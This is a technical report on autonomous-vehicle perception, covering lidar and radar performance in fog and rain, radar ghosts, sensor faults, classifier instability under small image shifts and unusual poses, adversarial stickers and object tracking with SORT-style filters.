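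When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars stopped detecting the panel at less than 25 metres, although the Velodyne models are rated to detect a similarly bright surface at 120 metres in clear air. With the braking assumed in the previous section, a car can stop within 25 metres from about 33 miles per hour. Real obstacles would often be harder to detect, because the panel reflected 90% of the light that hit it and moisture on its surface may have strengthened the echo.

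Recording the last echo as well as the strongest, and adapting the threshold for noise, added only a few metres to the lidars' range. Raising the laser power extended the range, but in bad weather the automatic control chose on average only level 5 of 7. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that the control didn't raise the power further because it was already receiving bright echoes from nearby fog. One of the Ibeo lidars, designed for combine harvesters in dusty fields, had a modified lens and a tinted cover that reduced false points, but its rated range was 120 metres instead of 200.

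In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) used the same chamber to train a model that predicts the lowest visibility at which one lidar can still measure a distance. The model describes the lidar it was trained on, and sensors have changed considerably since.

*Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information a lidar discards before any detector receives it. The researchers used a lidar that counts single photons and keeps the whole returning signal, in time steps that correspond to 15 centimetres of distance. They parked cars 10 to 20 metres away, released patches of artificial fog in front of them, and checked whether the echo from the known position of a surface was among the strongest peaks.

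In moderate fog, the car's echo was the strongest peak for only 26% of the beams aimed at it, among the two strongest for 53%, and among the three strongest for 66%. In the densest fog, it was among the three strongest for only 35%. An ordinary lidar, which reports at most two or three echoes per beam, would have missed the car's echo on the remaining beams.

Faint echoes from the car were only part of the cause. In moderate fog they kept on average at least 40% of their clear-air strength, about what a car 1.6 times as far away would return on a clear day. The fog often returned stronger echoes than the car did. Fog echoes can also suppress later ones, because a detector element that has just registered a photon cannot register another for a moment.

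Software that works on the full signal could therefore recover objects that are missing from the point cloud, but it is unclear how many. Ikeda and colleagues marked each surface's position from a recording made before the fog, even where the signal recorded in fog showed no peak, so some of the "lost" echoes may be unrecoverable.

### Do newer lidars solve the problem?

Some newer lidars, called frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidars, send out a continuous beam of steadily rising frequency instead of short pulses. The sensor mixes the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light, and the difference in frequency gives the object's distance and its speed towards or away from the sensor. FMCW lidar rejects sunlight and the beams of other lidars because they do not match the copy. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* notes that its components are more expensive.

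Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) say in *AevaScenes* that fog barely degrades a lidar that detects returning light by matching it to a copy of the light it sent. Most of them work for Aeva, which makes the lidar, and their evidence is a picture of a foggy scene with no measurement of the fog's density. The claim is also doubtful because fog scatters the lidar's own light. Scattered light that reaches the sensor still matches the copy, so matching alone does not reject it, and no detection method can recover light that never returns.

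*Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a fog chamber. Noise completely obscured the point cloud of a near-infrared lidar, the kind cars use, while an FMCW lidar with a longer, mid-infrared wavelength still measured the shape of a steel target. The target was only 1.62 metres away, so the experiment shows little about range on a road. On this evidence, FMCW lidar has a clear advantage against sunlight and interference but not yet against fog.

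Sources also disagree about how fog affects the two usual near-infrared lidar wavelengths, 905 and 1,550 nanometres. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* says 1,550 is less sensitive to fog. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) cites tests in which a 905-nanometre device measured up to 60% farther in fog than a 1,550-nanometre one. Bijelic and colleagues mention laboratory work that found no dependence on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres.

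The comparisons may disagree partly because they hold different things equal. Fog droplets are larger than both wavelengths and scatter them about equally, but water absorbs more light at 1,550 nanometres than at 905. At equal power, a 905-nanometre lidar should therefore do at least as well. But eye-safety rules allow much more power at 1,550 nanometres, so a complete sensor at that wavelength may still have the longer range.

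The British outdoor tests also suggest that a monitor should not judge a lidar's condition by point count alone, because the count can be highest when the signal is weakest. On a foggy August morning, the target's brightness rose as the fog cleared and levelled off once visibility reached about 750 metres. But the number of points on the target was higher in the fog than afterwards, and it also rose in heavy rain. Smith and colleagues suggest that the wet surface scattered more light.

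### Why radar passes through fog

A 77-gigahertz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while *FogDrive* gives the size of fog droplets as 1 to 40 micrometres. Droplets so much smaller than the wavelength hardly disturb the wave, so *FogDrive* adds fog to its camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged.

In *Degradation Resilient LiDAR-Radar-Inertial Odometry* (2024), researchers flew a drone around a 100-metre loop in a Norwegian university building, including a hallway filled with dense theatrical fog. There, the lidar returned only a few valid points on the walls and floor, all within 2 metres, and one lidar-based navigation program failed immediately. The fog did not affect radar-based navigation, though its estimates of height and heading drifted.

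Outdoors, fog also leaves water on surfaces. Smith and colleagues recorded a fog one March night in which visibility stayed low from about 3 a.m., but the radar echoes grew weaker over the following hours. They attribute this to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. The echo from a target 175 metres away was still weak after the fog had gone. Leaving radar data unchanged is therefore reasonable for fog in the air, but it underestimates the signal loss when the radar is wet.

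Raindrops are closer in size to the radar's wavelength and do weaken the signal. At 175 metres, the echo lost about 0.16 decibels for each millimetre per hour of rain, so rain of 10 millimetres per hour removed about 30% of the power. Because a radar echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance, a 30% loss shortens the range by less than a tenth. In the downpour of more than 100 millimetres per hour, which included some hail, the echo fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power, and the target almost disappeared.

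### Radar's coarse picture

The long wavelength that helps radar through fog also blurs its picture. The smallest angle at which a radar can separate two objects is roughly

angle in radians ≈ wavelength ÷ antenna width.

A radar with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide has an angular resolution of 0.039 radians, or 2.2°. Two objects 50 metres away must be about 2 metres apart for the radar to separate them by direction, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked car can merge with it. The antenna would have to be 2.2 metres wide, wider than most cars, to separate objects 0.1° apart, as some lidars can.

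Radar can also separate objects by distance or speed. Distance resolution depends on the range of frequencies in the signal, and a sweep of 1 gigahertz gives about 15 centimetres. A pedestrian walking out from behind a parked car may show up as a separate echo because they are moving. If they stand still at the same distance from the radar as the car, neither distance nor speed separates the two.

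### Ghosts

Radio waves bounce off walls, guardrails and other vehicles, and a radar cannot directly detect whether an echo took the shortest path. It places the object in the direction the echo came from, at half the total distance the wave travelled.

Suppose another car is 30 metres straight ahead and a metal guardrail runs parallel to the road, 4 metres to the side. Some of the radar wave travels directly to the car and returns by way of the rail. The return path is about 31 metres long, and the echo arrives from 15° to the side. The radar therefore registers a second object 30.5 metres away, about 4 metres beyond the rail, where there is no car.

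Radar ghosts are hard to reject because they come from real objects. The ghost of a car reflected by a rail moves when the car moves, at a believable speed, and persists for as long as the rail does. A map could show that nothing can drive beyond the rail, but a reflection from a wall or a lorry may place the ghost in a lane that other cars use. Other vehicles' radar signals can also produce false objects.

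### Why older systems ignored stationary objects

Radar uses the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of the echo, to measure speed along the line of sight. Once the software has corrected for the car's own motion, a broken-down lorry has a measured speed of zero, as does every other stationary object, including bridges, signs, parked cars and drain covers.

Older car radars measured height poorly or not at all. A sign 5 metres above the radar and 100 metres ahead is only 2.9° above the horizontal, but an antenna 5 centimetres tall cannot separate objects less than about 4.5° apart vertically. The radar therefore could not reliably distinguish the sign from a lorry stopped beneath it. A car that braked for every such echo would have braked repeatedly on clear roads, so engineers programmed many systems to discard stationary echoes or give them little weight. As a result, a system relying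 on radar could ignore a vehicle stopped in its lane.

The filter could also remove some moving objects. Narasimhan and colleagues describe a blind spot that any sensor measuring Doppler speed has. It measures only the part of an object's speed that points towards or away from it:

measured speed = **r̂** · **v**,

where **v** is the object's velocity and **r̂** is a vector of length 1 pointing from the sensor to the object. For something crossing at right angles to the line of sight, this is zero. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second, 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, has a measured speed of only 0.15 metres per second. Swinging arms and legs produce some faster echoes, but those are weaker. A person about to cross the car's path can therefore look almost stationary to a radar.

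### What imaging radar changes

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, direction and speed by combining many small antennas. Each pair of one transmitter and one receiver acts roughly like one element of a larger antenna, so 12 transmitters and 16 receivers can act like an antenna with 192 elements.

Measuring height removes the main reason for discarding stationary echoes. A radar with a vertical resolution of 1° can separate points 1.7 metres apart at a range of 100 metres, which is enough to tell a sign 5 metres up from a lorry on the road. The software can then keep the lorry's echo and ignore the sign's.

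4D radar's picture is still coarse. Narasimhan and colleagues write that it produces 100 to 1,000 times fewer points than lidar, which limits its ability to detect small or distant objects. They have a commercial interest in the comparison, but radar's longer wavelength supports their claim. An average frame of the Waymo dataset has 177,000 lidar points, so their ratio implies about 180 to 1,800 radar points for the entire scene. Measuring height does not eliminate ghosts either, although finer angular resolution may make some of them easier to recognise.

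### Weather, worn parts, misalignment and late data

Bad weather is only one cause of bad sensor data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* classifies faults in cameras, lidars and radars by origin. The paper comes with software that adds 94 simulated faults to recorded data.

| Origin | Examples | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fog, glare, mud on the window, radar reflections | Low contrast, missing points, false objects |
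| Hardware | Dead pixels, an ageing lidar laser, a failing radar amplifier | Fixed spots, shorter range, weaker echoes |
| Calibration | A sensor knocked out of position, drift with temperature | Normal-looking data in the wrong place |
| Sensor software | Frozen or late frames, lost data packets | An old scene, or gaps |
| Combinations | A cracked lens that lets in moisture, a worn scanner in fog | Irregular patterns that change with conditions |

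The distinction matters for repairs because a wiper can clear mud but cannot restore a worn laser. The causes also fall under different safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers sensors that work as designed but cannot cope with the conditions. Some faults involve both kinds of cause. A lidar's laser can also permanently destroy pixels in a camera.

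The classification lists possible faults but not how often they occur. The combinations come from pairing single faults rather than from recorded failures, and the severity levels in the software have not yet been matched to measurements of damaged sensors.

### Faults that look like valid data

A black camera image or a lidar frame with no points, not even from the road, is easy to recognize as a fault. The more dangerous faults produce data that would be normal in another situation.

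If a lidar is miscalibrated, turned by 1° from its assumed direction, its points are as sharp and numerous as before, but an object 100 metres away appears 1.7 metres to one side, about half the width of a lane. Gradual drift is especially hard to notice because each frame differs little from the one before, and each sensor appears to work normally when checked on its own. Comparing data from different sensors can reveal the misalignment.

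Late data are just as misleading. The 2026 fault software includes delays of one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera or lidar running at 10 frames a second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 to 16 metres in that time. A frozen camera is worse, because it keeps delivering a clear picture of an empty road after someone has stepped onto it. The picture shows no defect, so the vehicle's software must check when the sensor recorded it. That check fails if the sensor puts a new timestamp on an old picture.

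A slow loss of sensitivity is even harder to recognise. As a lidar's laser ages, points from distant and dark objects disappear first, so the remaining data resemble an emptier road. Fog can have the same effect. A missing point looks the same whether the beam passed into open sky, hit a black car, or faded on the way.

Software that looks for visible damage works better for some faults than for others. Aher tested a model that rates a camera's health from its pictures, using ten short clips with simulated faults. Its ratings followed the severity of underexposure and motion blur fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was only 0.12 for a lens out of focus and −0.16 for sensor noise, so the model tended slightly to rate a camera as healthier when its pictures were noisier. The sample is small and the faults are artificial, but they include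 the loss of fine detail needed to detect a distant pedestrian.

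## Classification: why small changes in the data change the label

A vehicle with a clear view of a pedestrian and clean data can still miss the pedestrian if the classifier assigns the wrong label or a confidence that is slightly too low. A network's scores vary continuously with the data, but the planner needs a definite answer. When a score is close to the boundary between two answers, a small change in the data can reverse the outcome.

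### From scores to a decision

A camera image enters a network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds strongly to one pattern, such as a vertical edge. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns, such as a wheel or a leg. Lidar software often sorts the measured points into a grid, summarises each cell in a few numbers and processes the grid much like an image.

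The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a raw score *z* for each class. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

Many detectors instead score each class separately, with a confidence of *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). In either case the class with the highest score becomes the label, and the detector reports the object only if the confidence exceeds a threshold.

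Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian's raw score is 0.04, which gives a confidence of 0.51. If the raw score falls to −0.04, the confidence is 0.49 and the pedestrian disappears from the list of objects. A second pedestrian with a raw score of 4 has a confidence of 0.98 and would stay on the list after a drop forty times as large. The distance between a score and the decision boundary is called the margin. Lowering the threshold gives the first pedestrian more margin, but it causes more false alarms and leaves some other object at the new boundary.

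Removing overlapping boxes also depends on a threshold. Suppose two people walk side by side in boxes of the same height, each 30 pixels wide, and the detector deletes the lower-scoring box when the overlap exceeds 0.5. If the boxes are 11 pixels apart, the overlap is 0.46 and the detector keeps both. If they are 9 pixels apart, the overlap is 0.54 and it deletes one, however confident it was about both people.

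Averaging several detectors smooths out some errors but can add another threshold. Vassilev and colleagues averaged five detectors' confidence in a stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero and requiring an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car reached its stopping distance. If four detectors score 0.90 and the fifth scores 0.21, the average is 0.76. If the fifth drops to 0.19, it counts as zero and the average falls to 0.72, below the required 0.75. They chose 0.75 to limit false alarms and do not offer it as a general safety standard. They note that a warehouse robot might manage with a lower threshold than a fast car.

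### Worst-case and random changes

How far a classifier's score moves depends on the pattern of the change in its inputs as well as the size. Suppose a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has 10,000 inputs and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Each input then changes by 0.01, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is too little for most people to notice. The score rises by 1 if every input changes in the direction that raises it, but typically moves by only about 0.01 if the directions are random, because most of the changes cancel out.

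If every input with a positive weight goes up and every input with a negative weight goes down, all the contributions have the same sign. The score changes by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If each input instead goes up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical change is

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The aligned change shifts the raw score a hundred times as far as the random one, although both alter every input by the same amount. For a pedestrian with a raw score of 0.5, the aligned change can reduce the confidence from 0.62 to 0.38, while the random change typically moves it by about 0.002. The ratio between the two score shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size.

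A deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier when the changes to its input are small enough. This explains how it can tolerate a good deal of sensor noise and still fail when someone designs a faint pattern to mislead it. Testers therefore cannot use random noise to measure a system's resistance to an attacker, or a search for the worst possible change to measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

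Most natural changes to an image fall between random noise and changes chosen to mislead the classifier. When a camera turns slightly, the pixels along every edge in the picture change together, some of them by a lot. Their effects on the classifier's output cancel less completely than those of random noise. How much such changes matter has to be measured by experiment.

### Small shifts and changes of size

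Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six versions of well-known image classifiers on 1,000 photographs. In one test, they cropped each photograph to a random square, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. The top label changed in about 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. In another, they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, and the label changed in 11% to 29% of cases. Enlarging the small picture by one pixel also changed labels. The shrunken pictures were unlike the networks' training images, so 5% to 14% is the fairer estimate for familiar scenes.

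The instability is surprising because a filter that slides over the whole image should respond to a wheel equally well anywhere. Azulay and Weiss traced part of the problem to subsampling, in which a network saves computation by keeping the filter's responses at only some positions, such as every second pixel. Suppose a filter responds only when a wheel is exactly centred under it, and the network keeps only the responses at even-numbered pixels. If the wheel moves one pixel from an even-numbered position, the network discards the response.

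A filter that responded more gradually, over several pixels, would leave some response at the positions the network keeps. According to sampling theory, samples capture a pattern fully only if they are at least twice as frequent as its finest variation. Many networks violate this condition repeatedly. One of the networks tested subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees an identical response for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Training on shifted copies of images helps, but Azulay and Weiss found that the networks learned to ignore shifts only in pictures similar to the training set.

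Later classifiers do better on a more realistic version of the test. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. They measured how often a random shift left the label unchanged, and for what share of images no permitted shift changed the label.

| Label unchanged after | ResNet-50 (older) | DINOv2 (newer) |
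|---|---|---|
| A random one-pixel shift | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| The worst one-pixel shift | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| A random shift of up to nine pixels | 91.6% | 95.9% |
| The worst shift of up to nine pixels | 69.8% | 84.2% |

The failures of DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta, are concentrated in a small share of the images. Only 6.5% of the images have any one-pixel shift that changes the label, but those images change label in roughly a third of such shifts. A tiny camera movement therefore makes no difference for most objects but often changes the label for a few. Both networks choose from 1,000 labels, many of them dog breeds, so some of these changes would not matter to a car.

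A detector must also put its boxes in the right places. If the picture moves by one pixel, the boxes should move with it and nothing else should change. Average precision can hide failures to do this, because a shift that makes the detector miss one pedestrian may make it find another. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) therefore proposes scoring the detector on the most favourable shift of each picture, then on the least favourable, and reporting the difference between the two scores.

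An object can also affect the labels a detector gives to other objects. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted objects from one photograph into another. Moving the pasted object slightly could change its own label and those of objects elsewhere. One likely reason is that the features a detector uses to label an object depend partly on pixels well outside its bounding box.

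Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, have the same problem. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, moved pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Any single shift changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and about 7% of Gemini's.

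In one example from a smaller open model, a two-pixel shift changed the answer about whether a picture contained two butterflies, and the probability swung widely instead of staying near 0.5. A model can therefore be highly confident in one frame and still be close to changing its answer. But the questions came from a benchmark designed to be hard for such models, and newer models have since replaced both commercial ones, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would miss a pedestrian. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) still found substantial instability in open vision-language models. Rotation disrupted them most, followed by overlaid text and changes of scale.

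A new camera can alter every picture a vehicle takes. *Improving Robustness of DNN-Dependent ADS* (von Stein, 2024), a doctoral proposal on driving software, lists such changes, including Waymo's move to fisheye lenses and Tesla's change of colour filter. An error caused by the lens can recur in every frame, unlike one caused by a random shift, which may appear in one frame and not the next.

### Unusual poses

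Photographs mostly show vehicles upright and from familiar angles, but after a crash a car may lie on its roof or a motorcycle on its side. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how Google's Inception-v3 classifier handles unusual poses. They used realistic 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, to generate pictures at random angles, positions and distances. The classifier labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly, but its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3% on the random poses.

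That figure is not an error rate for traffic, because the random poses included upside-down buses and objects so far away that they filled little of the picture. The effect of small turns is more relevant to driving. Turning an object by only 8° to 10° from some correctly classified poses changed the label. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference to overall accuracy.

Cummings cited these results as evidence that AI could not cope with familiar objects in unexpected poses. Results from later models have weakened that conclusion. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, and asked them to choose between two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

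| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, 40 milliseconds' viewing | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, unlimited viewing | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The rotated pictures were harder than a random sample. Ollikka and colleagues first tested another network, EfficientNet, on random rotations, and it had mislabelled nearly half of the rotated pictures they selected. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random rotations, which suggests a large improvement over Inception-v3, although Alcorn and colleagues also varied the distance and used different objects. Even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the best of the five image-only networks reached only 82% accuracy.

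The image-only networks seemed to rely on details more than overall structure. All five mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches. People made different mistakes when they had only 40 milliseconds to look, and almost none when they had longer. The five networks do the same amount of processing for every picture, however difficult, so they could not benefit from extra time.

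Gemini's score is evidence against the idea that learned vision inherently cannot handle unusual poses, but it does not show what Gemini did differently. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may compare each proposed label with the picture, or that Gemini's training data may have been different. A vehicle on the road has a harder task because it is not given two labels to choose between.

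More training examples of unusual poses could help, but such poses are rare in ordinary photographs. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that this would require collecting a very large number of examples or generating them from a large library of good 3D models, and no such library existed. Alcorn and colleagues had already found that training on difficult poses of their 30 objects did little to improve recognition of other objects in the same classes, so a classifier that has learned to recognise one overturned bus may still fail on another. Drones face a related difficulty when they view a familiar target from a new angle.

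### Texture, shape and background

A classifier can score well on a benchmark by using clues that people treat as secondary. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, then a standard network.

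The researchers then trained the same network on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. After this training, the network chose the shape 81% of the time. The result bears on Cummings's explanation of brittleness because it shows that at least this difference from human vision came largely from the training data, not from an ability the network lacked.

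Later models fall between the two. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the pictures to a range of vision-language models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* When they had to pick from a list of labels, most of the models chose the shape in 53% to 74% of cases. Changing the wording of the prompt could move one model's preference for shape between 49% and 72%. Size also seems to help. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their very large model came closer to human preferences than any before it.

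But the test is disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the added texture often contained parts of outlines and covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage over shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of clue at a time from pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. With texture smoothed away, an older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. With modern training, the network kept 62% on the 6 × 6 test. These results suggest that the older network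 depended mainly on small pieces of shape, such as the curve of a wheel arch, and less on surface texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the original test does not show a clear shape preference in a family of large models, although other evidence suggests they should have one. The 22% figure is therefore a poor summary of how classifiers work today. The broader point has held up better: two systems can agree on ordinary pictures while using different evidence, and disagree when one piece of evidence is missing. A lorry covered in a printed landscape would be an example on the road. Braking tests with reflective strips have found that clothing can matter too.

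Classifiers also use the background as a clue. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that they could often name the right class from the background alone. The paper also compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. The difference measures how much a classifier depends on the background, and the paper found that a mismatched background could cause errors.

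*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows the effect without pasting objects into images, using photographs of wild animals from twenty fixed cameras. Models trained at some locations performed poorly at new ones, and the drop was larger for classifiers than for detectors. Both lighting and background differed between locations, so the result does not isolate either cause. In traffic, the setting is usually informative because pedestrians are more common on pavements than on motorways, but a classifier that relies on it could give its lowest pedestrian scores to people on motorways, where they are in the most danger.

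### Objects outside the list

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has no suitable label for a sofa in the road. It can assign the nearest one or score the sofa as background, which removes it from the detected objects.

Softmax confidence is a poor guide to whether an object fits any of a classifier's classes, because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and a car gets raw scores of 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the car label a confidence of 0.79. If a sofa, which fits none of the classes, gets −3, −5 and −5, the evidence for every class is weak, but the differences are the same, so the car label still gets 0.79. Scoring each class separately avoids this problem, since a raw score of −3 then gives a confidence of 0.05, but the detector may then omit the sofa.

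Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list of labels with a written prompt and search the picture for regions that match it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested several of these detectors on road photographs with objects added by an image generator. Given the prompt "object on the street", the detector Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in certain parts of a picture, even when the added object was always a robot. An object's location affected detection more than its type did. Position in a road scene is tied to distance and apparent size, so some of these misses may come from limited detail. Whatever the cause, a larger vocabulary does not ensure that the detector finds the object.

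A vehicle can sometimes brake without a label, because lidar can show that something solid is in the lane. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco began to brake on that basis when it was no longer classifying the injured woman correctly. But the prediction module needs a label to distinguish a sofa, which will stay where it is, from a deer, which may run into the lane.

### Altered signs and false echoes

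An attacker tries to produce the aligned change from the linear example, or one close to it, by altering the object or the signal that reaches the sensor. Cummings describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. An attacker can also alter the signal by using laser pulses to create the false lidar points described earlier.

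Physical tests have shown that such attacks do not require access to the vehicle's computer. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, cites stickers and printed patches as evidence that attacks can persist across different conditions and models. But it warns that tests on fixed sets of images rarely capture the effects on a complete vehicle.

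A pattern that fools one model may not fool another, because it may be poorly aligned with the second model's weights. In the linear example, suppose the weights of a second classifier have the same sign as the first for only 60% of the inputs. The pattern that moved the first score by 1 then moves the second by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Models with similar training tend to share more weaknesses. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 in tests by Alcorn and colleagues, more than 99% also fooled two other classifiers trained on the same images, but 75.5% fooled a detector trained on different images. The tests used unusual poses rather than designed patterns, but they show how much the overlap can vary.

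Movement also makes the attack harder, because stickers meant to keep a stop sign hidden must work at most of the sizes and angles the camera records as the car approaches. In a 3,840-pixel camera with a 120° view, a sign 75 centimetres wide covers about 27 pixels at 50 metres and about 137 at 10 metres. A sticker 10 centimetres wide grows from 4 pixels to 18. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers the 40 metres between those points in three seconds, during which a camera running at ten frames per second records about 30 frames.

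von Stein's proposal gives further reasons why an error in a network may not become an error in driving. In an earlier study of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, small changes to individual pixels of recorded images had moved the predicted lane lines by an unacceptable amount. An attacker on the road seldom controls every pixel, however. Other software may limit how sharply the car steers in response to one bad prediction. An attack that does turn the car also changes the camera's view, and the pattern may not work from the new position. The reverse can happen as well, because steering errors that look harmless in single images can accumulate until the car leaves its lane.

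Additional sensors help more against some attacks than others. A false obstacle in the lidar data should not appear in the camera and radar data, so the software can flag it as suspect. An altered sign is harder to check because radar cannot read it. A stored map may show that a stop sign stands at the junction, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps can miss temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. Their simulations included graffiti and printed patches on a stop sign, as well as trees and vehicles in front of it. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, had the greatest effect on the detectors.

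## Tracking: what happens when labels change from frame to frame

At ten frames a second, a wrong label in a single frame lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car at 45 miles per hour travels 2 metres. The error is usually harmless if the tracker, the software that links detections over time, can keep following the object despite the wrong label. But if the tracker treats a relabelled pedestrian as a new object, the vehicle loses its estimate of where she is heading and needs several more frames to rebuild it.

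### From detections to tracks

Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, describe a tracker called SORT that is simple enough to follow step by step. According to *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025), it is the foundation for several later trackers. SORT stores the position, size and shape of each object's box, and how fast the position and size are changing. It then does the following for every new frame:

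1. It predicts where each known object's box should now be, assuming constant speed.
2. It matches new detections to the predicted boxes, choosing the pairs that overlap most in total and rejecting any pair that overlaps too little.
3. It corrects the position and speed of each matched object.
4. It starts a new track for each unmatched detection and deletes tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

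The correction uses a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of the prediction and the detection. In one dimension,

new position = predicted position + *K* × (detected position − predicted position).

The weight *K* is close to 1 when detections are precise and close to 0 when the prediction is more reliable. Suppose the tracker predicts that a pedestrian is 2.0 metres from the kerb, the detector detects her at 2.2 metres, and *K* is 0.5. The new estimate is 2.1 metres, and the filter also raises her estimated speed because she has moved further than predicted.

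A new track starts with a speed of zero and a large uncertainty. It goes through a probation period so that the tracker does not count one false detection as an object. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) describes a successor to SORT that treats new tracks as tentative for three frames.

A longer history gives a much better speed estimate. If *n* detections are Δ*t* seconds apart and have independent position errors of typical size *σ*, the best straight line through them gives a speed with a typical error of

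(*σ*/Δ*t*) × √(12/(*n*(*n*² − 1))).

With position errors of 10 centimetres and ten frames a second, the standard error of the estimated velocity is 1.4 metres per second after two detections, which is about walking pace. It falls to 0.3 metres per second after five detections and 0.1 after ten.

### Missed and relabelled detections

When the detector misses an object, the tracker relies on its prediction. That works for a frame or two if the object keeps moving as before. The greater danger is that the tracker deletes the track, and the next detection starts a new one with a speed of zero. SORT deletes a track after a single missed frame, partly because its constant-speed assumption predicts motion poorly over longer gaps.

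In *SimpleTrack*, Pang, Li and Wang (2021) examined every case in the Waymo dataset where their tracker switched an object from one track to another. Deleting a track too early caused 95% of the switches for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians. In their example, the detector finds an object in each of five frames, with confidence scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. A tracker with a threshold of 0.5 ignores the third and fourth detections, deletes the track, and starts a new one in the fifth frame.

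To reduce these switches, they added a second, lower threshold for detections. A weak detection cannot start a track, but it can extend an existing one if it appears where the tracker predicted. This cut the rate of switches from 0.46% to 0.08% for vehicles and from 0.96% to 0.42% for pedestrians.

A tracker can fail to match a detection whose label has changed, even if its box is in exactly the right place. The tracker in *CAMO-MOT* (2022) matches objects only within the same category, which helps it keep a cyclist separate from the parked car she is passing. But if her label changes to pedestrian, a tracker with this rule finds no match for the old track and starts a new one. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) shows a red bus that was given a new identity because the detector misclassified it.

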